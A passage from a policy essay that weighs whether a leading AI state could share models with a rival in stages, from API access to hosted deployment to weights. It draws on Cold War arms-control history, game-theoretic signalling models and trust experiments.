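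The obvious rival explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war and were both looking for ways to improve relations. They had already made one exchange to end the crisis. The Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, and the United States then removed its own from Turkey on condition that Moscow kept the arrangement secret. On this account, relations improved mainly because the crisis had frightened both men, and the speech only gave them an occasion to act.

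The two sides had also already done some of the work on a treaty. A Hoover Institution history recounts that President Eisenhower proposed technical talks on verifying a test ban in 1958, and that Soviet and Western scientists agreed on a monitoring system. In the American University speech, Kennedy announced that Khrushchev had agreed to high-level talks in Moscow, so the Soviet response had begun before the initiative. The initiative also required little of the United States, because it had not tested in the atmosphere since the previous November and could continue testing underground.

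Critics also thought the treaty required little sacrifice. An essay in The New York Review of Books (1970) called it the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion", and complained that the strategic arms negotiations that should have followed began seven years late. The criticism is fair if the treaty is judged as disarmament, but it is weaker against Osgood's method, since he wanted the first steps to require little sacrifice and expected the value to come from later ones.

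The later steps did come, but by the autumn of 1963 the exchange was slowing. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied it as "the Kennedy experiment", thought it had succeeded too well. The administration worried that Western publics now expected too much, West Germany objected, and an election year was approaching. Private talks and parallel cuts continued after Kennedy's death. Neither side cheated, but the talks and cuts ended when Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964 and the war in Vietnam escalated in 1965. A staged offer of AI would be just as exposed to elections, allies' objections and unrelated wars, and a sequence meant to run for years would probably face all of them.

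### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev followed Osgood's rules more closely than Kennedy had, but for a year and a half the White House did not reciprocate. At the end of July 1985, he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. Other countries could largely verify the halt with seismometers. Gorbachev extended it several times although the United States went on testing. In July 1986, the Soviet authorities let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The United States tested again in early February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests later that month.

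The Reagan administration gave several reasons for refusing. It wanted to keep testing for as long as American security depended on nuclear weapons, it doubted that anyone could verify a complete ban, and it pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of its own tests. It could also explain the offer without assuming goodwill, because the Soviet economy was in trouble and a halt to testing would slow an arms race that Moscow could no longer afford.

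American officials had interpreted an earlier Soviet initiative in the same way. Between 1953 and 1961, Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. Eisenhower's officials said that the cuts were forced by economic conditions and hardly mattered in an age of nuclear weapons. Khrushchev also undermined the gesture by boasting about Soviet missiles and promising that communism would bury capitalism. He abandoned the latest round of cuts in 1961, when Kennedy sought more money for missiles and called up reserves during the Berlin crisis.

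Both episodes suggest that a gesture does not persuade a rival if the initiator would have wanted to make it anyway. Offering API access has this problem because American companies already profit from selling it. Beijing could easily see the offer as an attempt to win customers, which it would partly be.

A similar case from the same years ended better. In 1983, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. In 1985, Gorbachev continued a halt to testing them and asked the United States to reciprocate, but the Reagan administration carried out a test instead. Congress did reciprocate in 1986, when it cut off money for tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained, and it kept some form of that restriction until 1995. If the United States made a similar gesture to China, it would have fewer people to appeal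 to, because no body in Beijing can overrule the party leadership as Congress overruled Reagan.

It is unclear whether the nuclear test moratorium achieved anything. The two governments opened new talks on testing in November 1987 and in December signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range missiles. The moratorium may have helped make Gorbachev credible, though American officials at the time gave it little credit. He declared another moratorium in October 1991. The American response came a year later, when Congress restricted nuclear tests and set a date for ending them. The United States has conducted no nuclear tests since.

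### Troops and warheads, 1988–91

Gorbachev made his largest gesture on 7 December 1988, when he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, whatever NATO did. The withdrawals went further than anything NATO had proposed in 14 years of talks. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that if Gorbachev carried them out, the threat of a surprise conventional attack on Western Europe would practically disappear.

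NATO took about five months to make its first substantial response. In May 1989, it offered to limit land-based combat aircraft and attack helicopters, which it had previously refused to discuss, and it also gave up a new short-range nuclear missile planned for Germany. In July 1990, it promised to treat nuclear weapons as a last resort. Bunn and Holloway consider the troop cuts the clearest case of GRIT in the period and the one with the most important results.

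Gorbachev's conciliatory steps also badly damaged him politically at home. Soviet generals complained that the West had given too little in return and, above all, that it refused to discuss its navies, where its lead was greatest. Many people who shared that view supported the attempted coup of August 1991. A leader who makes concessions without first securing any in return takes a risk with colleagues as well as with the rival.

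After the coup failed, the United States took the next step. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the country would bring home its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, and would take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store over 1,000 others. Bush also took long-range bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. He suggested that the Soviet Union respond but did not insist.

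Gorbachev answered eight days later and went further. He said he would withdraw all Soviet non-strategic weapons, more than 10,000, from outlying bases and ships, and take about 500 long-range missiles off alert. He also accepted Bush's proposal for talks on missiles with several warheads. Those talks produced the START II treaty, which the two countries signed in January 1993 but which never took effect.

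The Cold War was already over when Bush and Gorbachev made these cuts, which weakens what looks like the best case for unilateral steps. The two presidents had signed a treaty cutting strategic weapons in July 1991, and their officials had been talking about arms for years. Both governments feared that the Soviet Union would break up and leave thousands of small, loosely guarded warheads in the hands of new states or thieves. Moscow had already begun withdrawing weapons from the other Soviet republics before Bush spoke. Bush was therefore asking for something Gorbachev urgently wanted to do, and the defeat of the coup had just weakened the people who would have stopped Gorbachev.

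Bush's first step was also easy to reverse, which Osgood would have liked. Moving warheads to the United States required little sacrifice, and the president could have sent them back if the Soviet response had disappointed him. API access is similarly easy to withdraw. Dismantling came later, but by 1998, Bunn and Holloway reported, the two countries still had no comprehensive agreement on how to count or verify the warheads each had dismantled. The exchange was quick partly because neither side waited to arrange inspections.

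### Gifts and conditions

The historical record supports attaching conditions to conciliatory steps more strongly than laboratory experiments do. Bunn and Holloway classify nine episodes between 1953 and 1992. Five were conditional reciprocity, in which the initiator said what it wanted in return. All five brought some reciprocity, though the 1958 test moratorium collapsed after three years. Three were GRIT: Khrushchev's troop cuts, Gorbachev's troop cuts and Bush's withdrawals. The ninth was tit-for-tat, in which each superpower left the other's reconnaissance satellites alone.

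One reason is that a leader who names a condition can tell critics at home that the other side has to give something in return. Another is that a condition rarely comes as a surprise. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded every successful conditional step of the 1960s, so the initiator already had a good idea of how the other side would answer. In Lindskold and Finch's experiment, the conditional note came from a stranger, which may be why the conditional offer did worse there than such offers do in diplomacy.

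The list is also a selection of the most important attempts, and it omits the nuclear test moratorium of 1985–87, which would lower GRIT's score. Unanswered minor gestures presumably left fewer records than those that led to treaties, so any such count probably makes conciliation look more successful than it was.

Attaching conditions to a concession becomes difficult when the two sides don't have the same things to give. President Carter wanted to cancel the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill more by radiation than by blast, and he looked for a Soviet concession in exchange. The Soviet Union had no neutron bomb to cancel, so his officials asked for restraint in other areas. Moscow instead proposed that both countries renounce neutron bombs, and Washington rejected the offer as inadequate. The United States never deployed the weapon in Germany and got nothing in return.

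A state that leads in AI would face much the same problem. If it asked the rival to share equally in return for access to a frontier model, the rival could agree while giving up almost nothing, as Moscow could with neutron bombs.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

All these cases concern weapons that one side withdrew or stopped testing. Only one resembles a staged offer of AI, in that a leading state proposed to hand over a dangerous technology in stages. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give up its monopoly to an international body.

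The idea came from a report that Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, published in March. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was its main scientific author. The report argued that inspectors alone were unlikely to stop countries from diverting uranium to bombs, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Individual countries could still do safer work such as research. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have clear warning and comparable plants on theirs.

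That arrangement somewhat resembles hosted deployment on the rival's soil. But a government that seized a uranium plant in 1946 would still have needed time to make bombs, while one that extracted a model's weights could use them at once.

Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. The transfer would take place in stages. The United States would release some scientific information early, because other countries could not judge the plan without it. The authority would begin by surveying and taking control of raw materials. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over the remaining knowledge only when the whole system was working, including the punishments.

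Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order. Every country would first sign a ban on making and using nuclear weapons, then destroy its stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. Controls would come afterwards.

Each sequence would have left one side exposed partway through. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. If Washington had then decided the system was not working, it would have kept its monopoly and gained a map of Soviet uranium deposits and industry. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could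 not arm.

Both governments could see this when they first read the proposals, and the prospect of the dangerous stage, even without any actual cheating, was enough to make them refuse the first one. Small early steps do not help much if everyone knows that a large one has to follow and can work out who it will put at a disadvantage.

American actions that summer made the plan's later stages harder to believe in. On 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test it had planned for months. On 1 August, Truman signed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. A Soviet official could reasonably have doubted that a country that would not share with its closest ally would eventually share with its rival.

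In December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not proceed without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

Another explanation is that no order of stages could have worked. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and had spies inside the American project. He was unlikely to let foreigners own mines and factories in the Soviet Union under any timetable, and without the veto, a Western majority could have outvoted him. Much of this is true, and the sequence may have been less the cause of the failure than the clearest sign of a distrust that had other causes. But the sequence still gave each government a sound reason to refuse, even one that might have been wavering.

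Moving from API access to weights improves on Baruch's sequence in one respect. At the first step, the rival could use a working model and would know within days whether the access was real, whereas the Soviet Union would have received mainly scientific information. But if the leader asked for inspections or a halt to research early on and kept the weights until last, it would repeat Baruch's order almost exactly. The rival would have revealed its laboratories, and perhaps let its own programme lapse, by the time the leader had to decide whether to hand over the weights.

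The leader would reduce the problem by asking for little at first and saving its largest demands for the transfer of the weights. Nobody tried anything like this in 1946. But the leader would get little restraint from its rival in return for the early steps, and an American president might find that hard to defend.

### How quickly the steps came

The table gives the time from each initiative to the first substantial response.

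| Initiative | Date | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 14 June 1946 | Soviet counter-proposal, no agreement | 5 days |
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests | March 1958 | American halt | 8 months |
| Kennedy's speech | 10 June 1963 | Hotline agreement, then test ban | Under 10 days, then 6 weeks |
| Johnson's letter on missile defences | 1967 | Soviet agreement to negotiate | About a year |
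| Soviet pledge on anti-satellite weapons | 1983 | Congress stops tests against objects in space | About 3 years |
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests | August 1985 | None before the halt ended | More than 18 months |
| Gorbachev's troop cuts | 7 December 1988 | NATO offer on aircraft and helicopters | 5 months |
| Bush's withdrawals | 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev's withdrawals | 8 days |

Earlier events had prepared the way for both quick successes. By 1963, the governments had been discussing a test ban since the first technical talks in 1958, and they had recently frightened each other badly. In 1991, they were no longer really enemies, and the break-up of the Soviet Union gave them a deadline. The intervals in the table therefore measure only the last stretch of a much longer process. Counted from the 1958 talks, the response in the test ban case took five years.

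Low trust did not always prevent a reply, but it made replies slower or less complete. In 1967 President Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to suggest that both countries hold back from building missile defences. The Soviets agreed to negotiate only in 1968, when American satellites could already detect that work had stopped at one of the missile-defence sites around Moscow. The two countries signed a treaty in 1972. Agreement on weapons in space took about as long to become law. In 1963 both superpowers declared that they would not put nuclear weapons in orbit, and they signed a treaty in 1967.

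It also helped that both presidents had the legal authority to act alone. Bush could move warheads as commander-in-chief without asking the Senate, and Kennedy could stop nuclear tests. An American president could probably permit API access for Chinese users almost as quickly.

The inspections of data centres or training runs that the leader would want in return are likely to take longer to agree. In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev first hoped to ban all nuclear tests, but their negotiators could not agree on inspections inside the Soviet Union, as negotiators had also failed to do under Eisenhower. They got a treaty in six weeks by leaving out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors. Bush and Gorbachev did without inspectors. None of the quick exchanges required either government to let foreigners into a place it wanted to keep secret, whereas inspecting data centres or training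 runs would.

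## Whether conduct at one step predicts conduct at the next

Suppose the rival accepts API access, keeps to every condition for two years and sends all the incident reports it promised. The leader now has to decide whether to put a copy of its model on a server in the rival's territory. Two years of good behaviour may not be a good reason to go ahead, because a rival that planned to cheat might have behaved just as well to reach the later steps, where it would gain more by cheating.

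A clean record is evidence of good intentions only if a rival with bad intentions would probably have misbehaved. Scholars of international relations therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that would set back a hostile state much more than a friendly one. Gorbachev's withdrawal of six tank divisions from Eastern Europe was a good signal because a country planning to attack the West would have wanted them there. Incident reports are a poor signal because a hostile government can send them almost as easily as a friendly one.

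In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that two trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. They usually should be, because cooperating means giving up a chance to exploit the other side, which only an untrustworthy state wants. The difficulty is choosing a step of the right size.

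### How large the first step should be

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains a two-round version of Kydd's model. Two states choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, see what the other chose, and then choose again. A benign state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, while a hostile state would rather exploit it. Each state knows only its own type. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by *α*, which sets how much is at stake in the first round.

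If *α* is very small, hostile states cooperate in the first round, because they give up little and may lure the other side into trusting them when more is at stake. If *α* is very large, even benign states defect, because they would lose too much if they misjudged the other side. At values in between, benign states cooperate and hostile ones defect for the immediate gain, so cooperation in the first round identifies a benign state. Kydd showed that such a middle range exists no matter how little the two sides trust each other. This result challenges offensive realists, who think that states can never be sure enough of one another's intentions to stop preparing for the worst.

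The range can be very narrow, though. In the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use as an illustration, a state gets 2 from its favourite outcome and 1 from its second favourite. It gets nothing if both sides defect, and loses 1 if it cooperates while the other defects. Let *t* be the probability, in each state's eyes, that the other is benign. If *t* is below one half, these payoffs imply that first-round cooperation separates benign from hostile states when

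2*t* ≤ *α* ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

| Trust beforehand (*t*) | Smallest first step that works (*α*) | Largest first step that works (*α*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.50 |

At 30 per cent trust, the leader has plenty of room for error in sizing the first step. At 10 per cent, the first step has to put at stake between 20 and 25 per cent of what the second step does, and nobody can compare the value of API access with that of model weights so precisely.

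With AI, the first step is more likely to be too small than too large. The leader will start with an old model, a low cap on copies and full monitoring to limit the damage if the rival cheats. These restrictions also limit what the rival could gain by cheating, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will act at later steps. A rival that wants a frontier model's weights for its army is unlikely to risk its chance of getting them by briefly misusing last year's model.

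### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the rate at which the stakes rise. Suppose a rival with API access could cheat by distilling the model, which would gain it an amount *g*. If it waits and cheats at the next step, it will gain *s* times as much, but later, and a later gain is worth only a fraction *d* of an immediate one. An untrustworthy rival waits if

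*s* × *d* > 1

and if it waits, its good conduct at the present step shows nothing. Let *d* be 0.8, and let the leader begin with 30 per cent trust.

| | Stakes rise slowly | Stakes rise quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating now | 10 | 10 |
| Gain from cheating at the next step | 11 | 20 |
| Present value of that later gain | 8.8 | 16 |
| What a cheater should do | Cheat now | Wait |
| Untrustworthy rivals that behave well now | 50% (assumed) | 100% |
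| Trust after good conduct | 46% | 30% |

In the slow case, the table uses a cheating rate of one half for untrustworthy rivals, because governments vary in how patient they are and how much they fear getting caught. Good conduct then raises the leader's trust from 30 per cent to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46 per cent. If every untrustworthy rival cheated immediately, good conduct would prove trustworthiness. In the fast case, trustworthy and untrustworthy rivals behave identically, so trust stays at 30 per cent.

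Three slow steps would raise confidence that the rival is trustworthy from 30 to 77 per cent, if half of the remaining untrustworthy rivals cheated at each step. Confidence would stay at 30 per cent if the steps were fast, however many there were.

With these numbers, a cheater prefers to wait if the gain from cheating rises by more than 25 per cent from one step to the next. If misusing the weights is ten times as valuable as misusing the API, the leader needs 11 increases to get from the API to the weights. It could probably find that many by adjusting speed limits, copy caps and the model's age, but it cannot divide the transfer of weights into small parts.

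A cheater can also look further ahead than the next step. Suppose cheating would gain it 10 now, 11 at the next step and 100 when the weights arrive. Discounted by 20% per step, the 100 is worth 64 today, so the cheater behaves well at both earlier steps, even though the gain from cheating is barely larger at the second than at the first. A large final step that everybody knows about can therefore make all the smaller steps before it useless as tests of whether the rival will cheat.

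A rival that plans to cheat later also benefits from honest use of the model while it waits. In the slow case, if honest API use is worth 1.5 to the rival at each step, waiting brings it 1.5 now and 8.8 later, for a total of 10.3, compared with 10 from cheating now. The leader therefore learns less from good conduct at a generous first step than at a stingy one that offers the same opportunity to cheat.

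Doubt about the future has the opposite effect. If a cheater thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the next step will never come, perhaps because of an American election, *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.48. Even the gain of 20 is then worth only 9.6 today, so the cheater takes the 10 now. Following Osgood's advice to keep the opponent guessing about the next initiative would help expose cheats in this way.

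Good conduct can still be valuable when it reveals nothing about how the rival will behave later. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* points out that even a hostile state may behave well for a reward. The leading state may mainly want the rival's laboratories to avoid a dangerous line of research for two years, and it would go wrong only if it treated those two years as evidence of how the rival will behave once it has the reward.

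### How fast the stakes can rise

Economists have studied the same problem as "starting small". *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models a manager who decides how important a project to give a new worker. In each period, the worker either does the job, which benefits both of them, or betrays the manager, which ends the relationship. The gains and losses are proportional to the project's importance. Workers differ in how much they would gain by betrayal, and only the worker knows the amount. A good worker would rather keep the job forever than betray the manager, however important the project, while a bad worker will betray the manager sooner or later.

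If the stakes rise too quickly, bad workers wait to betray until they can gain more. In Hua and Watson's solution, the manager starts low and raises the stakes just fast enough that the worst remaining type of worker does equally well by betraying now or one period later. The worst types leave first, while little is at stake, and all the bad types have left by the time the stakes reach their maximum. The method works however few good workers there are, as long as the manager can start small enough.

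The rule for raising the stakes is

next stakes / present stakes = (*x* − Δ) / (*x*δ)

where *x* is what the worst remaining type would gain by betrayal and Δ is what a period's honest work pays, both at full stakes, and δ is the discount on the next period. In one of their numerical illustrations, honest work pays 1 per period, δ is about 0.905 and the worst type would gain 30. The stakes can then grow by 6.8 per cent per period at the start. When the only bad workers left are those who would gain about 11.5, growth has to slow to 0.9 per cent, because these workers are nearly as patient as honest ones and will wait for a small improvement.

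In the model, a leader that has seen two clean years should slow down, because any cheats that remain are the patient ones. People usually reward a good record, so a real leader would want to speed up.

Lower trust also means starting with lower stakes and taking longer to raise them. In another of Hua and Watson's examples, the manager begins at about 30 per cent of full stakes if one worker in three is good, and at 17 per cent if one in five is. Reaching full stakes takes nearly twice as long in the second case.

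Hua and Watson also require a plan that the manager won't want to change partway through. If a plan were so slow that every bad worker betrayed in the first period, the manager would know that anyone still there was honest and would want to jump straight to full stakes. But a bad worker who expected that jump would behave well for one period to get it. The leader in a staged offer would face similar pressure to skip stages after a successful year, from companies that want Chinese customers and from diplomats who want something to announce. A rival that expected the leader to give in would have good reason to behave well until then.

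The manager in the model has an easier task than the leader would have in sharing AI. The manager notices every betrayal immediately, can respond by giving the worker no more work, and can vary the stakes continuously. These assumptions are fairly reasonable for a copy cap on an API, but they fail completely for weights.

### What people did in the laboratory

In most tests of GRIT, the experimenters scripted one player's moves, so the tests couldn't show whether real partners cooperate early in order to exploit the other player later. In two later sets of experiments, real people played on both sides.

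Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played it as a game repeatedly for money, giving 8,046 observations. The experimenters told each player their own type, benign or hostile, and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. They varied the first round from a fifth as important as the second to twice as important.

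Cooperation at small stakes was weak evidence that a player was benign. Fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in the first round were benign when that round was worth a fifth of the second, compared with nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much. But benign players were much less willing to risk cooperating at the higher stakes. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round's stakes were between these two levels, as Kydd's model predicts.

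Initial trust mattered more than the model predicts. When each player had a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60 to 80 per cent of the pairs in which both players were benign failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. This is discouraging because Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. Even if the right first step exists, it may not persuade the people who see it. The players were undergraduates playing for a dollar, and there is little reason to think that security officials are more trusting.

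Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, asked whether being able to trust in gradual steps works better than an all-or-nothing choice. They recruited 684 students for 48 sessions of a game between senders and receivers. In each round, a sender could refuse to trust the receiver and take a guaranteed 24 points, or choose low, medium or high trust. In the baseline version, a sender who chose high trust earned 56 points if the receiver honoured it and nothing if the receiver defaulted. With low trust, the sender earned 32 or 20 points respectively. After every round, the game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing. Other groups played an all-or-nothing version, in which the sender could choose only no trust or high trust.

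One in eight receivers was a computer that always honoured trust. In the harshest version, another three in eight were computers that always defaulted, and the players knew this. The table shows the players' joint gains, on a scale where 0 means nobody ever trusted and 1 means full cooperation throughout.

| Version of the game | Gradual trust allowed | All or nothing | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
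| Baseline | 0.332 | 0.456 | Yes, all or nothing did better |
| Misplaced trust costs the sender more | 0.266 | 0.314 | No |
| Honoured trust gains the sender less | 0.380 | 0.384 | No |
| Smaller gains, and three in eight receivers always default | 0.130 | 0.012 | Yes, gradual trust did better |

Gradual trust did better only in the harshest version, where senders in the all-or-nothing game mostly refused to trust anyone. In the baseline, enough receivers were honest that high trust was a reasonable gamble, and senders who tested their partners first wasted rounds in which both could have earned more. Even in the harshest version, senders who could start small did slightly worse on average than if they had never trusted anyone, though they lost much less than senders who had to choose between full trust and none.

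The students' conduct at low stakes was a poor predictor of their conduct at higher stakes. In the opening round of the baseline game, human receivers honoured low trust 59 per cent of the time, medium trust 29 per cent and high trust 24 per cent. This roughly matches the theory, in which a dishonest receiver imitates an honest one while the stakes are low and defaults when they rise.

Kartal and colleagues also found that receivers tended to honour high trust more often in the all-or-nothing game than in the gradual one. They suggest that receivers may take frequent testing as a sign that nobody expects them to be honest, which weakens their wish to be. If governments react the same way, a long list of probationary conditions might produce some of the bad behaviour it was designed to detect. This is plausible, though in Beijing such a reaction seems more likely to come from national pride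 than from hurt feelings.

Relations between the United States and China most resemble the harshest version of the experiment, because each government thinks the other quite likely to cheat and the losses could be severe. That favours starting small over going straight to something like Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory. The experiment offers less support for ending with the transfer of weights. If a receiver defaulted after a sender chose high trust, the sender lost one round's points and could refuse to trust that receiver again, whereas a leader that has handed over weights can't get them back.

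### Why the last step is different

In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) model two players who each choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it. Each player benefits from the other's cooperation but is made worse off by its own. Disarmament is one of their examples, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild once a country has destroyed them.

In most repeated games, a player punishes cheating by withdrawing its own cooperation. Here cooperation can't be withdrawn, so a player can only punish by refusing to increase it further. If one player went straight to full cooperation, it would have no further increases to withhold, and the other would have no reason to match it. Both sides therefore have to increase cooperation gradually and always hold some back.

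In one numerical example, each player gains one point for each unit of the other's cooperation and loses half the square of its own level of cooperation. Both would do best if each cooperated at a level of 1. If a point in the next period is worth 0.8 of a point now, the best path that self-interested players can sustain starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.5, 0.56 and then 0.59. It keeps rising towards 0.8 but never reaches it.

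Cooperation stops short of the ideal because the exchange becomes less favorable as the level rises. At a level of 0.8, a player who adds one more unit of cooperation loses 0.8 points in every period from now on. In return, it gets the other side's next unit, which is worth 1 point per period but starts a period later, so it is worth only 0.8 today. Beyond that level, each player would do better to stop. Lockwood and Thomas show that the result holds whenever losses and gains change smoothly, however patient the players are, although more patient players get closer to the ideal.

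The first step on this path is the largest, at 0.4, and the next three are 0.1, 0.056 and 0.037. In staged sharing of AI, by contrast, the largest step comes last and is the only irreversible one.

If both governments are purely self-interested and can reason ahead, the promise of model weights gives the rival no reason to behave well at the earlier steps. Once the rival has the weights, the leading state has nothing further to withhold, so the rival drops whatever restraint it promised in return. The leading state foresees this and keeps the weights, and the rival foresees that it will.

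The leader can end API access and hosted deployment, so a rival that cheats at either step still has something to lose. Two self-interested governments could therefore keep up both steps for as long as both benefited, but neither should expect the weights to be shared. If the first two steps were also irreversible, the same reasoning would rule out hosted deployment and then API access, and the sequence would never begin.

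Several considerations weaken this conclusion without overturning it. The rival may be trustworthy, and even a modest chance of that changes the analysis. Kartal and colleagues cite a 1982 result that doubt about the other player's motives can sustain cooperation for a time in a game with a known end. But the leader would need to be very confident in the rival before releasing the weights, and an earlier good record is least informative when the final prize is large.

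Regular deliveries of newer weights, modelled on Stafford and Trager's deal, would avoid the problem of a known final step. This would work only if the rival kept wanting newer weights and the leader stayed ahead.

The leader could also try to keep something it can withdraw after the transfer, such as technical support or a supply of chips. In an earlier version of their paper, Lockwood and Thomas found that letting players reverse a small part of their cooperation made more cooperation possible. Reversibility makes cheating more profitable, but it also makes punishment harsher, and when the reversible part is small, the second effect is larger. The threat of withdrawal would work only if support or chips still mattered a good deal to a rival that already had a working frontier model.

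If the leader insists on a final step, gradualism may be the wrong approach. Kartal and colleagues explain that partners generally can't build a relationship step by step towards a known end, because with each round they have less future cooperation to lose. They point to a 2004 experiment with a fixed number of rounds, in which the successful relationships between employers and workers had high wages and high effort from the start. Two governments willing to begin with that much cooperation would have little need for a staged offer.

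### Whether the rival can predict the leader

The rival has to judge the leader's intentions as well. A leader that never means to hand over the weights can keep every commitment at the API and hosting steps and gain the rival's restraint at both. The rival may worry more about what the leader will do with its own AI once it is far enough ahead.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could reassure its adversaries on that point. They doubt that AI will necessarily make possible a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get one's way by every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. But an adversary that expected the United States to gain such an advantage and use it to threaten the adversary's survival might start a war to prevent it.

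They give two reasons why present conduct is a poor guide to later conduct. One is that the balance of power could shift. The United States behaves as it does today partly because other countries can harm its interests, and a country with overwhelmingly powerful AI might no longer care about such harm. Even a very large sum pledged now could be trivial to an economy that AI had transformed.

The other is a type shift, in which the leader's intentions themselves change. A president who sincerely promises restraint will leave office, and power may change the people who hold it. Patell and Guest express the rival's tolerance for this risk as

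*p* ≤ *c* / *V*

where *p* is the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive, *c* is the cost to the rival of fighting now, and *V* is what it would lose to an aggressive leader later. If war would cost the rival 20 and domination would cost it 100, it holds back only while *p* is 20 per cent or less. Over the several presidencies that a staged sequence might last, 20 per cent is not a generous allowance.

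Patell and Guest show that a leader can't prove its good faith by giving away something valuable if the cost is sunk, meaning that the leader bears it whatever it does later. A restrained leader would give up as much as it expects to lose in the war that it hopes to avoid. An aggressive leader would give up at least as much, because avoiding war also gives it the chance to dominate. If the leader would lose 10 from war and gain 50 from domination, a restrained leader would give up at most 10 and an aggressive one up to 60.

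Giving a rival cheap access to an older model is mostly a sunk cost of this kind. The leader gives up some advantage now, but the gift doesn't give it more to lose by turning on the rival later. Sharing weights is somewhat different because it makes the rival harder to dominate, whatever the leader's character.

Patell and Guest think penalties that depend on later behaviour are more promising. The simplest is damage to reputation, which the United States would suffer if it publicly promised to respect other countries' sovereignty and then broke the promise. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments may have little power left to punish the United States.

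A more concrete version is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States forfeits if it breaks its word. One proposal is for the United States to house many AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after a violation. For this to restrain an aggressive leader, the chips have to be worth at least as much as domination, which may be more than any Congress would agree to put at risk. A dominant United States might also take the chips back.

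The strongest assurance would be a "foreclosure guarantee", which makes aggression impossible or very difficult. For example, American AI systems might lack the abilities needed to attack another country, or might reliably refuse to help with an attack. The rival would have to verify that this was true of every system it knew about and that there were no secret ones. The guarantee would also have to hold for each new generation of models, and developers don't yet know how to make even one generation refuse reliably.

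Some less ambitious measures are available now. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, and Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, including a covert one. Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might help. They also warn that a public promise about AI weapons could alarm the people it was meant to calm, because they might conclude that such weapons are close.

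They reply to the pessimist that the United States may not need to convince anyone completely. Their hardest case assumes a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. Real governments are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and what it would do then. In the example above, a rival certain that the United States will gain the advantage finds a preventive war worthwhile once it puts the chance of American aggression above 20 per cent. If the rival sees only one chance in four of the United States ever gaining the advantage, that threshold rises to 80 per cent. A small improvement in America's reputation might be enough to keep the rival's estimate below the threshold. The rival might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the assurance has to last only until then.

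This is a good argument about preventing war, but staged sharing requires more from the rival than peace. A government confident enough not to attack may still want its own frontier programme in case that confidence is misplaced. The uncertainty that makes war look unnecessary also gives it a reason to continue its research, because it might still win the race. Partial reassurance could therefore be enough for a rival to accept API access and share some safety information, but not to stop frontier research.

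## What each side can check and take back at each step

A state that shares AI would have to look for betrayals, unlike the manager in Hua and Watson's model, and with each step it can see less and take back less. The rival also has things to check, but its position generally improves with each step, from most exposed when it has only API access to least exposed when it holds the weights.

### What the leader sees through an API

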